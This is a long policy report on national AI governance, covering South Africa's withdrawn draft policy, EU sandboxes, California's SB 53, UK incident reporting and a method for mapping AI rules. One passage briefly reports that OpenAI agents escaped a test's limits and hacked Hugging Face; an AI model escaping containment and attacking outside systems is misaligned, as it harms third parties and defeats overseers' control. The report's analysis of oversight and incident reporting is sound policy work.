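- an ombudsperson to hear challenges to AI decisions
- an insurance fund for people harmed by AI, modelled on the country's Road Accident Fund
- a safety institute
- a centre that would use AI to monitor public services

The published draft gave work to existing regulators, including those for communications, data protection, competition and finance, and also created a new regulatory authority. The existing regulators would meet in a forum and share sandboxes. A bank might have answered to its usual supervisor, the data-protection regulator and the new authority for the same system. In February, the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) had described the plan as relying on several existing regulators rather than a single AI regulator.

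The department planned to design the institutions and secure funding in 2026/27, and to carry out everything else in 2027/28. The timetable had already slipped, since the policy was due to be finalised in 2025/26 and the draft appeared ten days after that financial year ended.

Michalsons, another law firm, reported that critics feared so many bodies would fragment the rules and stretch the country's limited supply of AI specialists, but the firm itself thought new structures were necessary for accountability. If South Africa could hire 30 technical specialists, roughly the number at Britain's institute in May 2024, seven bodies would get about four each. A single team serving the existing regulators would have a better chance of testing anything difficult.

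The draft failed for a different reason. In April, the news outlet News24 found that it cited academic journals that did not exist, apparently because someone had used AI to produce the references. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, confirmed the fictitious sources and withdrew the draft on 26 April (SAnews, *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy*, 2026). The cabinet approved the withdrawal in June (SAnews, *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy*, 2026). ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026) records the formal notice of 12 June. This was partly a failure of ordinary care, since checking a reference list doesn't require AI specialists.

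The redraft is late too. Malatsi appointed an independent expert panel in May, and the department initially aimed to publish a new version for comment in January 2027, according to Reuters' *South Africa targets January 2027 for revised AI policy after earlier withdrawal* (2026). By October the plan was to take it to cabinet by March 2027 and seek public comment only afterwards, according to van Rooyen's *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* (2026). If the cabinet approves it at the end of March and allows 60 days for comment, as before, the consultation will close at the end of May at the earliest.

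In November, officials told the South African parliament's communications committee that they had no mandate to brief it on the redraft of the AI policy. *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that members of parliament were considering a dedicated AI act, so they may not wait for the redraft.

Schwab and colleagues found no South African provision on general-purpose AI in any of their four areas, so for now South Africans depend on older law. The Protection of Personal Information Act restricts significant decisions based solely on automated profiling, and the Information Regulator already enforces it. A short guide to using that act against an unfair AI decision would help people sooner than an ombudsperson with no budget.

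### Capacity, legal tradition and distant developers

A government's capacity affects which policies it can carry out more than which ones it drafts. Prabhakar and colleagues point out that a state with its own large computers can support independent testing, while one that depends on imported hardware and foreign cloud services has fewer options. But Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have all drafted bills that would place demanding duties on developers, and three of the four are in the lower half of Schwab and colleagues' index of national weight. Officials need far more resources to judge whether a developer's tests were any good than to put a testing duty in a bill, and none of the four countries has reached the stage of judging tests.

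Governments save money and time by assigning AI governance to existing institutions. Schwab and colleagues counted 144 bodies with a role in governing general-purpose AI, and almost four in five existed before they took on that role. Of the 31 created for AI, only four have enforcement powers, and one of those four is still only proposed in Kenya's bill. A new body typically needs a statute before it can penalise anyone, while an established regulator can start with the powers it already has.

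Legal tradition influences which of these powers a government uses. The EU, which has long regulated product safety, mostly allows AI systems on conditions. Peru put its prohibitions in criminal law, and India extended its platform liability rules. South Africa acknowledged in its draft that flexible, experimental regulation was outside the country's "established regulatory tradition", which suggests that its sandboxes would have needed more preparation than British ones.

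A law borrowed from another tradition can also struggle to win political support. Chile's government modelled the latest text of its AI bill closely on the EU's act, and universities, companies and civil-society groups all opposed it at public hearings. Two Chilean experts told Schwab and colleagues that they expected the bill to go no further in its present form. The government that took office in March 2026 has not supported it, so the borrowing may not be the main reason for the bill's difficulties.

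The absence of frontier developers pushes governments towards regulating the organisations they can reach, such as banks, employers, online platforms and their own suppliers. Schwab and colleagues consider this absence a better guide to a country's AI rules than the country's general importance. Their evidence can't fully establish that, because they excluded the United States and China, leaving no country with a frontier developer for comparison. Since all twenty jurisdictions they studied lack one by their definition, its absence can't explain why Korea passed a general statute while Japan relies on guidance.

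The definition also depends on where a developer has its headquarters. France has Mistral and Canada has Cohere, but Schwab and colleagues judged that neither had trained a model with enough computing power to qualify. Britain is harder to classify because Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company. British officials may have closer contact with its researchers than Kenyan officials do, even if the final decisions are made in California.

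A country without a frontier developer can still bind foreign ones if its market is valuable enough, as the EU and Korea have tried to do. Smaller countries may hope to benefit from those rules without copying them. Schwab and colleagues describe a disagreement about whether this will work. Some argue that other countries gain little, because a developer can sell the same model everywhere and give the full safety documentation only to European customers. Others argue that smaller countries do benefit, because the EU's code of practice requires changes to the model itself, and making a less safe version for each smaller market would cost more than it saved.

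Both views could be right about different duties. If a developer makes a model harder to misuse in order to satisfy the AI Office, a Swiss customer probably gets the safer model too. But a Swiss applicant whose bank refuses a loan needs an explanation from that bank, and only a law that binds the bank can require it to give one.

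## Where do the instruments help or obstruct one another?

Governance instruments help one another mainly by providing evidence that others can use. A test result can lead to a duty on a developer, a sandbox trial to clearer guidance, and an incident to a new rule. This requires someone to receive the evidence and someone to act on it by a set date. Governments have often arranged for someone to receive the evidence, but have less often obliged anyone to act on it.

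### From a test result to a duty on a developer

Britain's Zero Energy hacking test gave a clear warning but created no legal duty. In November 2026, OpenAI published GPT-6.2 Astra's system card four days after the AI Security Institute finished its tests, so even an official with the power to order changes would have had little time to use it.

That same month, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee described the gap in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists ten weaknesses in British AI rules, including the lack of statutory access to models, of independent checks on safety claims and of a "power to stop". On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected compulsory independent testing. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), he argued that frontier development is concentrated in the United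 States and China, and that Britain could lose access to foreign technology if it legislated alone. Constantin (2026), in *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*, notes that Reynolds spoke after a week of warnings from the prime minister and MI6, the foreign intelligence service.

The risk of losing access is greater for some of the ten gaps than for others. A developer has less reason to delay a British release over a duty to report serious incidents than over a compulsory test, because a reporting duty requires little work if no incidents occur.

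Other countries have also separated technical skill from legal power. Schwab and colleagues counted 31 AI-specific bodies, of which four have enforcement powers: the EU's AI Office, two in the United Arab Emirates and the proposed Kenyan one. Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but none has told that body to watch for breaches of the jurisdiction's AI prohibitions.

An advantage of this separation is that developers will probably show more to testers who cannot punish them. A government could keep that advantage by leaving the institute without powers and requiring a regulator to respond to the institute's findings within, say, 14 days, either by ordering a change or by publishing its reasons for not doing so.

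A regulator would also need a legal standard to apply. Most of the evaluation provisions that Schwab and colleagues studied name a type of test without saying what counts as a pass, and no prohibition in their sample specifies the capability level that triggers it. A regulator that received the Zero Energy result would therefore have nothing to compare it with.

### From a sandbox lesson to guidance or law

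The most detailed account of how lessons should travel under the EU's AI Act comes from Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2026), in *MARLA*. One of them works at the AI Office. The name stands for five stages:

1. Map: turn a legal requirement into something that people can test.
2. Assess: run the tests.
3. Report: describe the results in a form that others can compare.
4. Learn: combine the lessons from many cases.
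5. Adapt: change the product, the guidance or the law.

In this cycle, companies work at the local level, authorities at the national level, and bodies such as the AI Office at the European level. Rules come down through these levels and evidence goes up, but each level moves at a different speed. A company can change its testing in days or weeks, while national guidance may take months and an amendment to the Act takes years.

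A lesson from testing can easily stay within the company that learned it. When Buscemi and colleagues tested a Luxembourg bank's chatbot for bias, they found that its safety filter refused some requests from members of one community and accepted equivalent requests from others. The bank decided to fix the problem. Other companies probably have similar filters, but the bank had no duty to tell an authority because the Act reserves formal reporting for more serious matters.

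#### Testing MARLA on one lesson

The trial of Covenance, an Italian start-up, is a better test because it was meant to produce lessons for regulators. Covenance's AI agent helps companies assess the privacy risks of their data processing. The company joined a pilot run by EUSAiR, an EU project that helps countries set up sandboxes, and EUSAiR's lawyers played the national authority.

| Stage | What happened |
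|---|---|
| Map | The team identified transparency as the main legal duty, and Covenance asked for tests of accuracy and robustness as well |
| Assess | Testers compared an American and a European language model in three languages, and tried to trick the agent into accepting incomplete answers |
| Report | Covenance and EUSAiR received the results, including how the agent behaved with and without its guardrails |
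| Learn | EUSAiR saw that Covenance had to pay for all the computing, which limited the number of tests |
| Adapt | Covenance added guardrails and agreed to test in every language it would use |

The lesson about computing costs matters to other countries because, if small companies can't afford many tests, sandbox evidence will mostly reflect the products of richer ones. EUSAiR learned of this problem, but it was only standing in for an authority and could not change the rules. Buscemi and colleagues write that the observation "would be" sent to the AI Office, which might then consider shared computing or shared costs. They don't say who would have to decide or by when.

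A real sandbox will have a firmer route for influencing the rules. National authorities must report annually to the AI Office and the European AI Board, where national governments coordinate, and can use these reports to recommend changes to the Act. But the first report is due a year after a sandbox opens. If a country opens its sandbox on the last permitted day, 2 August 2027, its first report will be due eight months after the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems begin. The Commission must take the reports into account only "where appropriate".

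MARLA helps find where a lesson stops being passed on, in this case between the national and European levels, but it does not show how to fix the problem. Buscemi and colleagues accept that their cases show only that the model can describe such a process, not that using it improves the outcome. They also count the publication of an EU code on labelling AI-generated content as an example of adaptation, because the code was missing during the Covenance trial. The code filled that gap, but they offer no evidence that the trial influenced it.

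They also cite a review of ten years of financial sandboxes that found limited evidence of benefits beyond the participating firms. *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (2026) gives a practical reason to expect the same problem in AI: regulators and companies often lack the technical infrastructure to produce evidence they can both use.

### From an incident to a new rule

Schwab and colleagues treat a duty to report incidents as a chain with four parts: someone to report to, an event that triggers the report, a deadline, and a consequence for not reporting. They found 27 active provisions on reporting serious AI incidents. Nineteen state no consequence, and only three state both a deadline and a consequence. Two of these are in EU law, and the third is a Brazilian rule for the courts.

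Britain has no such duty. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and data. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, to ask what reporting requirements covered such incidents and whether they were adequate. In the letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Onwurah requested an answer by 18 September.

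Narayan (2026) told the business committee on 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In November the committee listed mandatory incident reporting as one of ten gaps. In early December, more than four months after the incident, reporting was still not mandatory.

Parliament can make ministers respond to a committee's recommendations more easily than it can get them to change the law. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, examines Britain's fragmented regulation and the difficulty of getting a remedy. Its 20 recommendations include due-diligence duties for developers. The government had two months to respond (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*), but it could meet that deadline by rejecting every recommendation.

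The EU has a more regular opportunity to turn incidents into rules. The AI Act, as passed in 2024, requires the Commission to consider every year whether to amend the Act's lists of high-risk uses and banned practices. The Commission can use incident reports in that review, but it does not have to change anything.

#### Harm that appears across several models

The EU has nobody to combine reports from different developers, and no instrument that Schwab and colleagues studied makes an institution responsible for harm that becomes visible only across several models. If five companies' models shared a weakness and each caused four minor incidents a year, each company would see four isolated faults, but someone who read all the reports would see twenty incidents with a common cause.

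Some financial regulators require firms to review their incidents together and look for common causes. A government could give an AI institute the same job across companies, since its staff have the technical knowledge to recognise a shared weakness. The institute would need companies' incident reports, including those on near misses, but not the power to issue fines.

### Disclosure, incident reports and outside checks in California

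California has tried to connect these steps in one law. Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish the framework they use to manage catastrophic risks. Developers must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

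The reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services, which must publish an anonymised summary every year from 2027. Also from 2027, the California Department of Technology must recommend each year any changes needed to definitions such as "frontier model", but the legislature doesn't have to adopt them.

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), describes the theory behind SB 53, which is to respond to a version of the Collingridge dilemma by producing evidence for later rules. The law lets companies design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose the evidence, and relies on government bodies to check their claims.

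Checking compliance is the weakest part of California's SB 53. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) finds that the law requires no independent audits and creates no dedicated regulator. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will depend on media reports, tips from whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Whistleblowers may help less than this suggests. Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group of employees the law protects.

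The proposed Assure Act would add the missing checks by placing outside auditors in major AI companies. It would also cover more companies and extend to model development, according to Washenko (2026) in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*. Lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls of mandatory audits, according to Johnson (2026) in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. One danger is that an auditor who wants to be hired again will go easy on the company that pays. An audit can also meet the legal requirements without detecting the harm, as New York's hiring audits show.

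Singer and colleagues say California needs to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models, make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The last could make the whole arrangement ineffective. If models inside a company began to improve their successors within days, a risk could grow sharply before the 15-day deadline passed, and an annual review of definitions would be far too slow.

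SB 53 could also miss incidents that look small individually. It defines a catastrophic risk partly by death or serious injury to more than 50 people in a single incident. If criminals used two companies' models in separate weapon attacks and injured 30 people in each, neither attack would meet that threshold. Schwab and colleagues cite research that found the law has no mechanism for combining related incidents, no duty to report near misses, and no way to escalate a case on the grounds that the harm would be irreversible.

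Supporters see the modest demands of California's SB 53 as a strength. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* presents disclosure as a way to build the information that later policy will need. That is reasonable, but it means other states should judge SB 53 partly by what they can learn from it. New York and Illinois have already adopted similar frameworks, although California has not yet published its first annual summary of incidents.

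### Waivers and the rights of people in a trial

A sandbox that relaxes a rule can remove a protection that another law was meant to guarantee. Britain's proposed AI Growth Lab poses this risk across the whole economy. *AI Growth Lab* (2025), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, proposed a sandbox that would make "targeted regulatory modifications", under safeguards, for AI products that existing regulation hinders. The consultation ran from October 2025 to January 2026.

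The case for the AI Growth Lab is that regulators' existing sandboxes often cannot override a statute, as the law firm RPC explains in *UK proposes AI Growth Lab*. Companies in the lab would run time-limited pilots under individual licences. The government and the relevant regulators would supervise these pilots together, so one trial could cover a product that falls under several regulators. The consumer organisation Which?, in *DSIT consultation on proposed AI Growth Lab*, prefers this approach to separate sandboxes but warns that definitions of consumer vulnerability are inconsistent.

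ITPro's *The tech industry reacts to the UK's AI Growth Lab* cites a government review in which about 60% of businesses were reluctant to adopt AI because of policy and regulatory hurdles. The figure does not show which rules deter them. The law firm Bird & Bird, in *The UK government has announced plans to introduce regulatory sandboxes*, argues that Britain's problem is partly a lack of AI rules, which leaves companies uncertain. If so, clearer guidance would help many of them without waiving any rules.

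Influence's *February AI policy update* (2026) summarises four conditions that Elsa Donnat of the Ada Lovelace Institute has set for sandboxes. The innovation should serve the public interest, testing should protect safety and fundamental rights, companies should remain viable after they leave the sandbox, and the evidence should lead to democratic reform.

The second condition is the most urgent for the Growth Lab. Suppose a licence let a lender replace human review of loan refusals with an AI system. An applicant in the trial would lose a chance to correct a mistake, while the company and future customers would get most of the benefit. The licence could protect the applicant by guaranteeing human review on request and automatic compensation for wrongful refusals. The lender could still test the system on everyone who did not ask for review.

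The third condition affects the fourth. A company that can't survive without its waiver will press the government to make the waiver permanent, whatever the trial shows. DSIT included a section on making successful changes permanent. A ministerial order might be quick, but a vote in Parliament would be a better test, because a permanent change removes a protection from everyone, including people who never took part in the trial.

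### Promotion and oversight in one ministry

A ministry that promotes AI and also oversees it has a reason to play down bad news. In September 2026, Narayan held posts in the Cabinet Office and in the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, whose secretary later rejected compulsory testing. In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a single government package that combined help for British AI firms with protection from AI threats.

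Combining the two jobs has benefits. Officials who talk to companies every week learn about new products early, and one minister can settle a disagreement that two departments might argue over for months. But a minister who has just announced an investment by a developer will find it awkward to stop that developer's next model.

Outside appointments can add to the problem. In her September letter, Onwurah objected that Matt Clifford was to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research, while taking a global lobbying role at Anthropic. She asked how the government would protect commercially valuable information. Clifford could stay out of particular decisions, but that would help less if much of the agency's work involved AI.

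The government could keep promotion and policy in one body and give a separate regulator the power to stop a model. Utah does something similar by requiring its licensing agency's signature on every sandbox agreement.

### Competition for technical staff

Institutes, sandbox authorities and rights regulators all need people who understand AI systems, and so do AI companies. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, identifies capacity as one of the main challenges for EU countries, along with coordination and making sandboxes attractive to companies. If each of the 27 EU countries needed only five technical specialists for its sandbox, together they would need 135, roughly four times as many as Britain's institute had in May 2024.

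Hiring engineers would solve only part of the problem. The Covenance testers had no specialists in data-protection law, so they wrote the test cases themselves and assumed what the correct answers were. Even with an engineer and a lawyer on the same case, a regulator might still need somebody who knows the industry.

People in this small field move between organisations. Since working on the report *Trust but Verify*, one writer has joined the California office that receives incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI. Such moves spread knowledge, but they also mean that a government may train specialists for the companies it oversees. Countries can reduce competition for specialists by sharing a sandbox or lending institute staff to regulators, though testers on loan are unavailable to test new models.

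### Delays that weaken credibility

Postponing one instrument can hold back the others. Buscemi and colleagues expected the EU's high-risk duties to generate most of the formal evidence on how companies meet the Act's requirements, and that evidence does not yet exist in mature form. Delaying these duties therefore gave the people writing the overdue technical standards more time, but left them without some of the experience they could have learned from.

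Delay also rewards companies that doubted the original deadline. A provider that prepared its hiring tool for 2 August 2026 spent the money 16 months before it had to, while a rival that waited for a postponement kept its money and may wait again as December 2027 approaches. If enough companies wait, few will be ready, and that will become an argument for another delay.

A government can limit the damage by postponing only the duties that depend on the missing work. If the EU had not delayed the duty to notify people, regulators would have had at least some complaints to learn from.

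### Does constant experimentation make law unstable?

The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) argues that the AI Act has made experimentation permanent. The Act lists evidence-based regulatory learning as an objective of its sandboxes and provides for authorities to recommend revisions to the law. The 2026 amendment extended testing in real conditions and allowed the AI Office to run its own sandbox. On this view, companies and citizens face rules designed to keep changing, and the Act determines who bears the uncertainty while officials learn.

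Buscemi and colleagues reply, in effect, that learning can make the law more stable. The Act leaves basic questions open, such as when an update changes a system so much that it needs a new assessment. If authorities in different countries answer differently, companies face uncertainty even if the text stays the same. Shared evidence can help those authorities reach consistent answers. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* makes a related case for SB 53, arguing that incident reports let lawmakers base rules on demonstrated risks.

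The evidence so far supports the reply. The EU postponed its deadlines because preparations were unfinished, before legislators could learn anything from most of the required sandboxes. The objection is stronger when an experiment changes what people can claim. A company can adjust to a new test method if it has enough notice, but someone refused a loan during a trial may get only one chance to appeal.

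## How can a national AI governance map be drawn?

To draw a national AI governance map, someone has to read every one of the country's AI policy documents and record who must do what, by when, and what happens if they don't. The map also records where a search found no answer. A list of policies alone doesn't show whether a regulator has to act on a test result, or whether there is a working office to support a right to contest a decision.

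The work goes in this order:

1. State the purpose and the cutoff date.
2. List the instruments.
3. Split them into provisions.
4. Code each provision, which means filling in the same fields for every one.
5. Record the searches that found nothing.
6. Ask experts to check the result.
7. Publish it as a numbered version.

Schwab and colleagues offer the best public model for most of these steps. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers covered 20 jurisdictions and recorded 101 instruments, 382 provisions, 205 confirmed absences and 144 governance actors (bodies with a role in governing general-purpose AI). The work took at most about two weeks of one person's time per jurisdiction, so even a small ministry could spare the staff to map its own country.

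### Purpose and cutoff date

A team needs to settle the map's purpose first because it determines which documents belong in it. Schwab and colleagues wanted to compare rules on general-purpose AI, so they left out laws that only happen to cover it. Their map is therefore blank for South Africa, despite the country's older rules on automated decisions. That is reasonable for their purpose, but if software refused someone a loan, a legal-aid office relying on the map might wrongly tell them that no law could help. Schwab and colleagues also left out defence and national security instruments, because governments often don't publish them and a count of the published ones would be misleading.

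A cutoff date keeps a team from combining rules that were never in force together. Shifting that date by even a week can matter, because the EU's postponement of its high-risk duties took effect three days before the cutoff for Schwab and colleagues' map. A map with a cutoff a week earlier would give outdated starting dates for those duties.

The team should also say in advance whether the map will include bills, regional laws and older general laws. It should usually include the older laws, since they provide much of the protection people can use today.

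### From documents to provisions

Schwab and colleagues began with two inventories, UNESCO's country profiles and the OECD's AI Policy Navigator. They then searched official gazettes, statute databases and the websites of ministries and regulators. They used the same search terms everywhere, whether or not they expected to find anything, and checked each instrument against its official text.

Prabhakar and colleagues advise evaluators to finish this list before judging anything on it. Otherwise, an evaluator who dislikes a weak result can add a favourable document. They also recommend checking whether a later instrument has amended or replaced each document.

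Schwab and colleagues listed an official document only if at least one passage directs an identified actor to do something, which excludes catalogues of good practice and research reports. They exempted national strategies from this requirement but labelled them as strategies so that readers wouldn't mistake aspirations for duties. They also published twelve examples of rejected documents, with reasons, so outsiders can check their decisions.

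Next, the team splits each instrument into provisions. Suppose one section of a law requires developers to test a model before release and hospitals to monitor it every year. The section needs two records because the actors and the timing differ. Schwab and colleagues normally made one record per section and split it further in cases like this. A country whose laws have long sections can therefore seem to have fewer provisions than one whose laws have short sections, so the number of records is a poor measure of how much a country regulates.

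### What to record about each provision

The example entries in this table describe a right to human review in an invented country, Arvania.

| Field | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | What harm does the provision address? | Unfair automated decisions |
| Lifecycle stage | Does it apply during design, training, testing, release, use or retirement? | Use |
| Responsible actor | Who must act? | The organisation whose software made the decision |
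| Addressee | Who receives the report, answer or result? | The person who asked for a review |
| Trigger | What event starts the duty? | A request for human review |
| Deadline | How long does the actor have? | 30 days |
| Consequence | What happens if the actor does nothing? | A fine from the data-protection authority |
| Legal force | Is it binding law, guidance, a strategy or a bill? | Binding law |
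| Budget | Does the body in charge have money and staff for this? | No money this year |
| Operating status | Can anyone use it today? | In force, but the authority has not opened |

Each record should also contain the exact text, a citation and the coder's level of confidence. The coder should not guess. Schwab and colleagues recorded a risk only if a specific passage supported it, and never inferred it from the industry concerned. A guideline for banks, for example, doesn't necessarily address the risk of a financial crisis.

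Recording each feature of a provision in a separate field can reveal faults that a count of provisions would miss. By recording the lifecycle stage, Schwab and colleagues found that fewer than one in three risk-assessment provisions apply to a model before its release. By recording the addressee, they found that fewer than a quarter require anyone to share the assessment with a named authority. Under most of these provisions, an organisation could find a serious risk in its own system and keep the assessment to itself. Schwab and colleagues also found that 90 of the 136 provisions on evaluation let organisations assess themselves.

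They did not check staff or budgets. These are easier to check for one country than for twenty, because a national team can read the budget and call the office.

A map should describe operating status in more detail than "in force". The AI Act's right to an explanation, for example, formally applies already but will be hard to use before December 2027, and a map should record both facts.

### Testing whether a duty is complete

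The four-element test for incident reporting uses the fields for addressee, trigger, deadline and consequence. Schwab and colleagues consider a duty unenforceable in practice if any of these is missing. Applied to five of the provisions they found, the test gives these results:

| Provision | Addressee | Trigger | Period | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | National authorities, or the AI Office for some providers | Serious incident | Set by a graduated schedule | Fines |
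| EU AI Act, Article 55 | AI Office | Serious incident | None fixed | Fines |
| Brazil's rule for courts | Another public body | Adverse event involving generative AI | 72 hours | Corrective action |
| India's cyber-incident guidelines | CERT-In, the national cyber agency | Cyber incident, including some AI-assisted attacks | Six hours | None stated |
| South Korea's financial guidelines | Financial supervisor | Incident that has threatened or could threaten the financial system | None fixed | None stated |

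Only Article 73 and the Brazilian rule pass. South Korea's guidelines do worst, but they are the only ones that cover incidents that have not happened yet. A map that recorded only "pass" or "fail" would leave out this useful coverage, so the team should keep all four entries.

A coder who finds no consequence in a guideline should also check the statute behind it, which may contain a penalty. The same approach works for other duties. For a duty to test a model, the coder would ask who runs the test, what counts as a pass, who sees the result and what happens if the model fails.

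### Recording what is missing

An empty cell in a map can mean that a country has no rule or that nobody looked. Schwab and colleagues recorded a confirmed absence only after a researcher had examined every type of source and an outside expert had read the country report and identified no other instrument. If they could not finish the search, they marked the coverage as uncertain. Prabhakar and colleagues similarly distinguish "absent" from "not scorable", and ask evaluators to log the documents they searched, the terms they used and the date.

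A confirmed absence is still weaker evidence than a provision, because a better search may find something the first one missed. The risk of missing a provision is higher when researchers can't read the language well. Schwab and colleagues relied on AI-assisted translation for documents in Arabic, German, Hebrew and Korean, and checked it by translating the text back.

Many of their 205 recorded absences apparently mean only that one instrument lacks a certain kind of provision. The total can't be the number of areas in which a country has no rule, because twenty jurisdictions and four areas of governance make only 80 combinations. Incident reporting accounts for 78 of the absences, but only ten jurisdictions have no reporting provision of their own. A national team should record provisions missing from one instrument separately from those missing from all of the country's rules, because a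 law without a reporting duty leaves no gap if another law contains one.

A provision can also appear absent because of how it was defined. Schwab and colleagues counted a reporting duty only if actual serious harm triggers it, so their data can't show whether a country requires near misses to be reported.

### Asking people who know the country

Schwab and colleagues interviewed experts on Canada, Chile and Japan, and had experts on the other seventeen jurisdictions check written reports. They learned from the experts on Japan, Chile and the United Arab Emirates that some non-binding guidance in those countries changes what companies do, which the documents alone did not show.

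Governance can also be weaker in practice than the documents suggest. The Canadian expert said that Canada's voluntary AI code carries little weight because the major frontier developers have not signed it.

Such findings belong in an additional field for practice. If a coder changed the legal force of Japan's guidance to "binding", readers would not learn that no statute backs it and that a new government could drop it without a vote. The team should also consider what each expert has to gain. An official who runs a complaints scheme may overstate how well it works, so it helps to ask a lawyer who has tried to use it.

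AI can speed up the coding if people check its work. Schwab and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude to help with 471 of their 587 records, mainly to find provisions and suggest entries. A researcher then compared each of these records with the original source and confirmed or corrected every field.

### Publishing versions

A numbered version lets readers see what the team knew on a given date. Schwab and colleagues have published their lists of instruments, governance actors and definitions as version 1.0.0, but they share the provision records only on request. Some errors are hard to resolve without those records. For example, their summary table shows a provision on evaluation for Taiwan, but their text lists Taiwan among four jurisdictions that have none. A reader with the provision records could probably resolve this discrepancy in a few minutes.

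Each new version should list changes in the law separately from corrections to the map. If the number of filled cells rises from 14 to 16, readers need to know whether parliament acted or a researcher found two old provisions. The team should keep earlier versions available, since someone may have based a decision on them.

### What broader maps reveal and hide

Other maps cover more countries or documents in less detail. The OECD (2025) says its Navigator contains policies from more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations. Users can filter them by status, starting year and whether they are binding. Official contact points, who help update it, know their countries' policies well but may want those policies to look good.

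The Navigator is a quick way to find out what a country has adopted. But each entry covers a whole policy, so someone who looked up South Korea's AI Basic Act under "binding" might not learn that it has no channel for reporting serious incidents. Governments that want to start their own map can also use a short questionnaire described in the OECD's *Pilot for the AI Policy Toolkit*.

In *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies*, Azin and Zandhessami (2025) used OECD data to draw matrices and networks that link each national AI strategy's objectives to its policy instruments and to its methods of anticipating technological change. They found that the most coherent strategies strongly linked economic goals to funding for innovation. They also found that ethical goals and regulation were often poorly matched.

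A map like this can show that a government has announced an aim without choosing a tool to achieve it, but not whether a chosen tool binds anyone. The study gives its sample only as "15-20" strategies, which makes the results hard to check.

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) start from risks instead. They compare the documents in CSET's archive of AI laws and policies with the 24 types of risk in the MIT AI Risk Repository. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* explains that they tested five language models against six human reviewers on six documents, then used the model they selected, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to classify more than 950 documents.

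*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) uses these classifications to study 684 US federal documents. Nearly half of the documents mention security weaknesses in AI systems, but only 73, or 11% of the total, describe measures against them in detail. Only nine mention risks from interactions between AI agents. Reading a few famous laws would not show how much attention officials and legislators pay to these risks.

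However, the attention an industry gets in these documents doesn't show how well it is protected. In a separate survey of 272 experts, the typical rating for finance was "extremely vulnerable" for 17 of the 24 risks, yet only 93 of the federal documents mention the industry. Hung and colleagues don't conclude that the government neglects finance, because the archive generally leaves out laws that aren't specific to AI, and banks already have to follow many of those. The 684 documents also include proposals that never became law. The study ends on 20 January 2026, so it doesn't cover the executive order of June 2026 on access to frontier models.

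Machine coding adds its own errors. The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that the model tends to overstate coverage when a document contains language about governance. An earlier version of its *AI Governance Map* told readers to disregard the result for one category, "governance failure", because the model did not interpret that category well enough.

Small error rates matter most for rare topics. Hung and colleagues report 38 documents that mention environmental harm. If the model had wrongly flagged 3% of the documents that don't mention environmental harm, about 20 of those 38 would be mistakes. A national team with a hundred provisions can avoid this by having a person check every one.

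### A worked example

Suppose Arvania's government wants to know which gap in its AI rules to fill first. Its team draws a grid of five risks by five functions and, in each cell, enters the strongest provision it found. A provision is "operative" if it is law, has a funded body behind it and carries a consequence, and "binding" if it is law but lacks one of the other two.

| Risk | Assess the risk | Test the system | Restrict it | Report incidents | Put harm right |
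|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous model capabilities | Voluntary | Voluntary | None | Voluntary | None |
| Unfair automated decisions | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary | None | Binding |
| Faulty medical AI | Voluntary | Operative | Operative | Binding | None |
| AI-assisted fraud | None | None | Operative | Voluntary | None |
| Job losses | Voluntary | None | None | None | None |

Fourteen of the 25 cells (56%) have a provision, but operative coverage is only three cells (12%). Nine of the fourteen provisions are voluntary, which leaves five binding ones (20%). Two of those five don't work properly, because the right to human review has no funded authority to enforce it and the law that requires hospitals to report faulty AI sets no penalty.

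A government could raise its coverage to 76% by publishing voluntary guidelines for five of the empty cells, but its operative coverage would remain at 12%.

Both percentages depend on the design of the grid. Testing a model for job losses makes little sense, and neither does banning job losses. If the team had left out those two cells from the start, the same rules would produce 61% coverage and 13% operative coverage. The team should therefore fix the grid before it starts coding. If it could not complete its search for two of the 11 empty cells, it should report coverage as between 56% and 64%. The team should also score the quality of each provision separately, because a filled cell shows only that a provision exists and how much backing it has.

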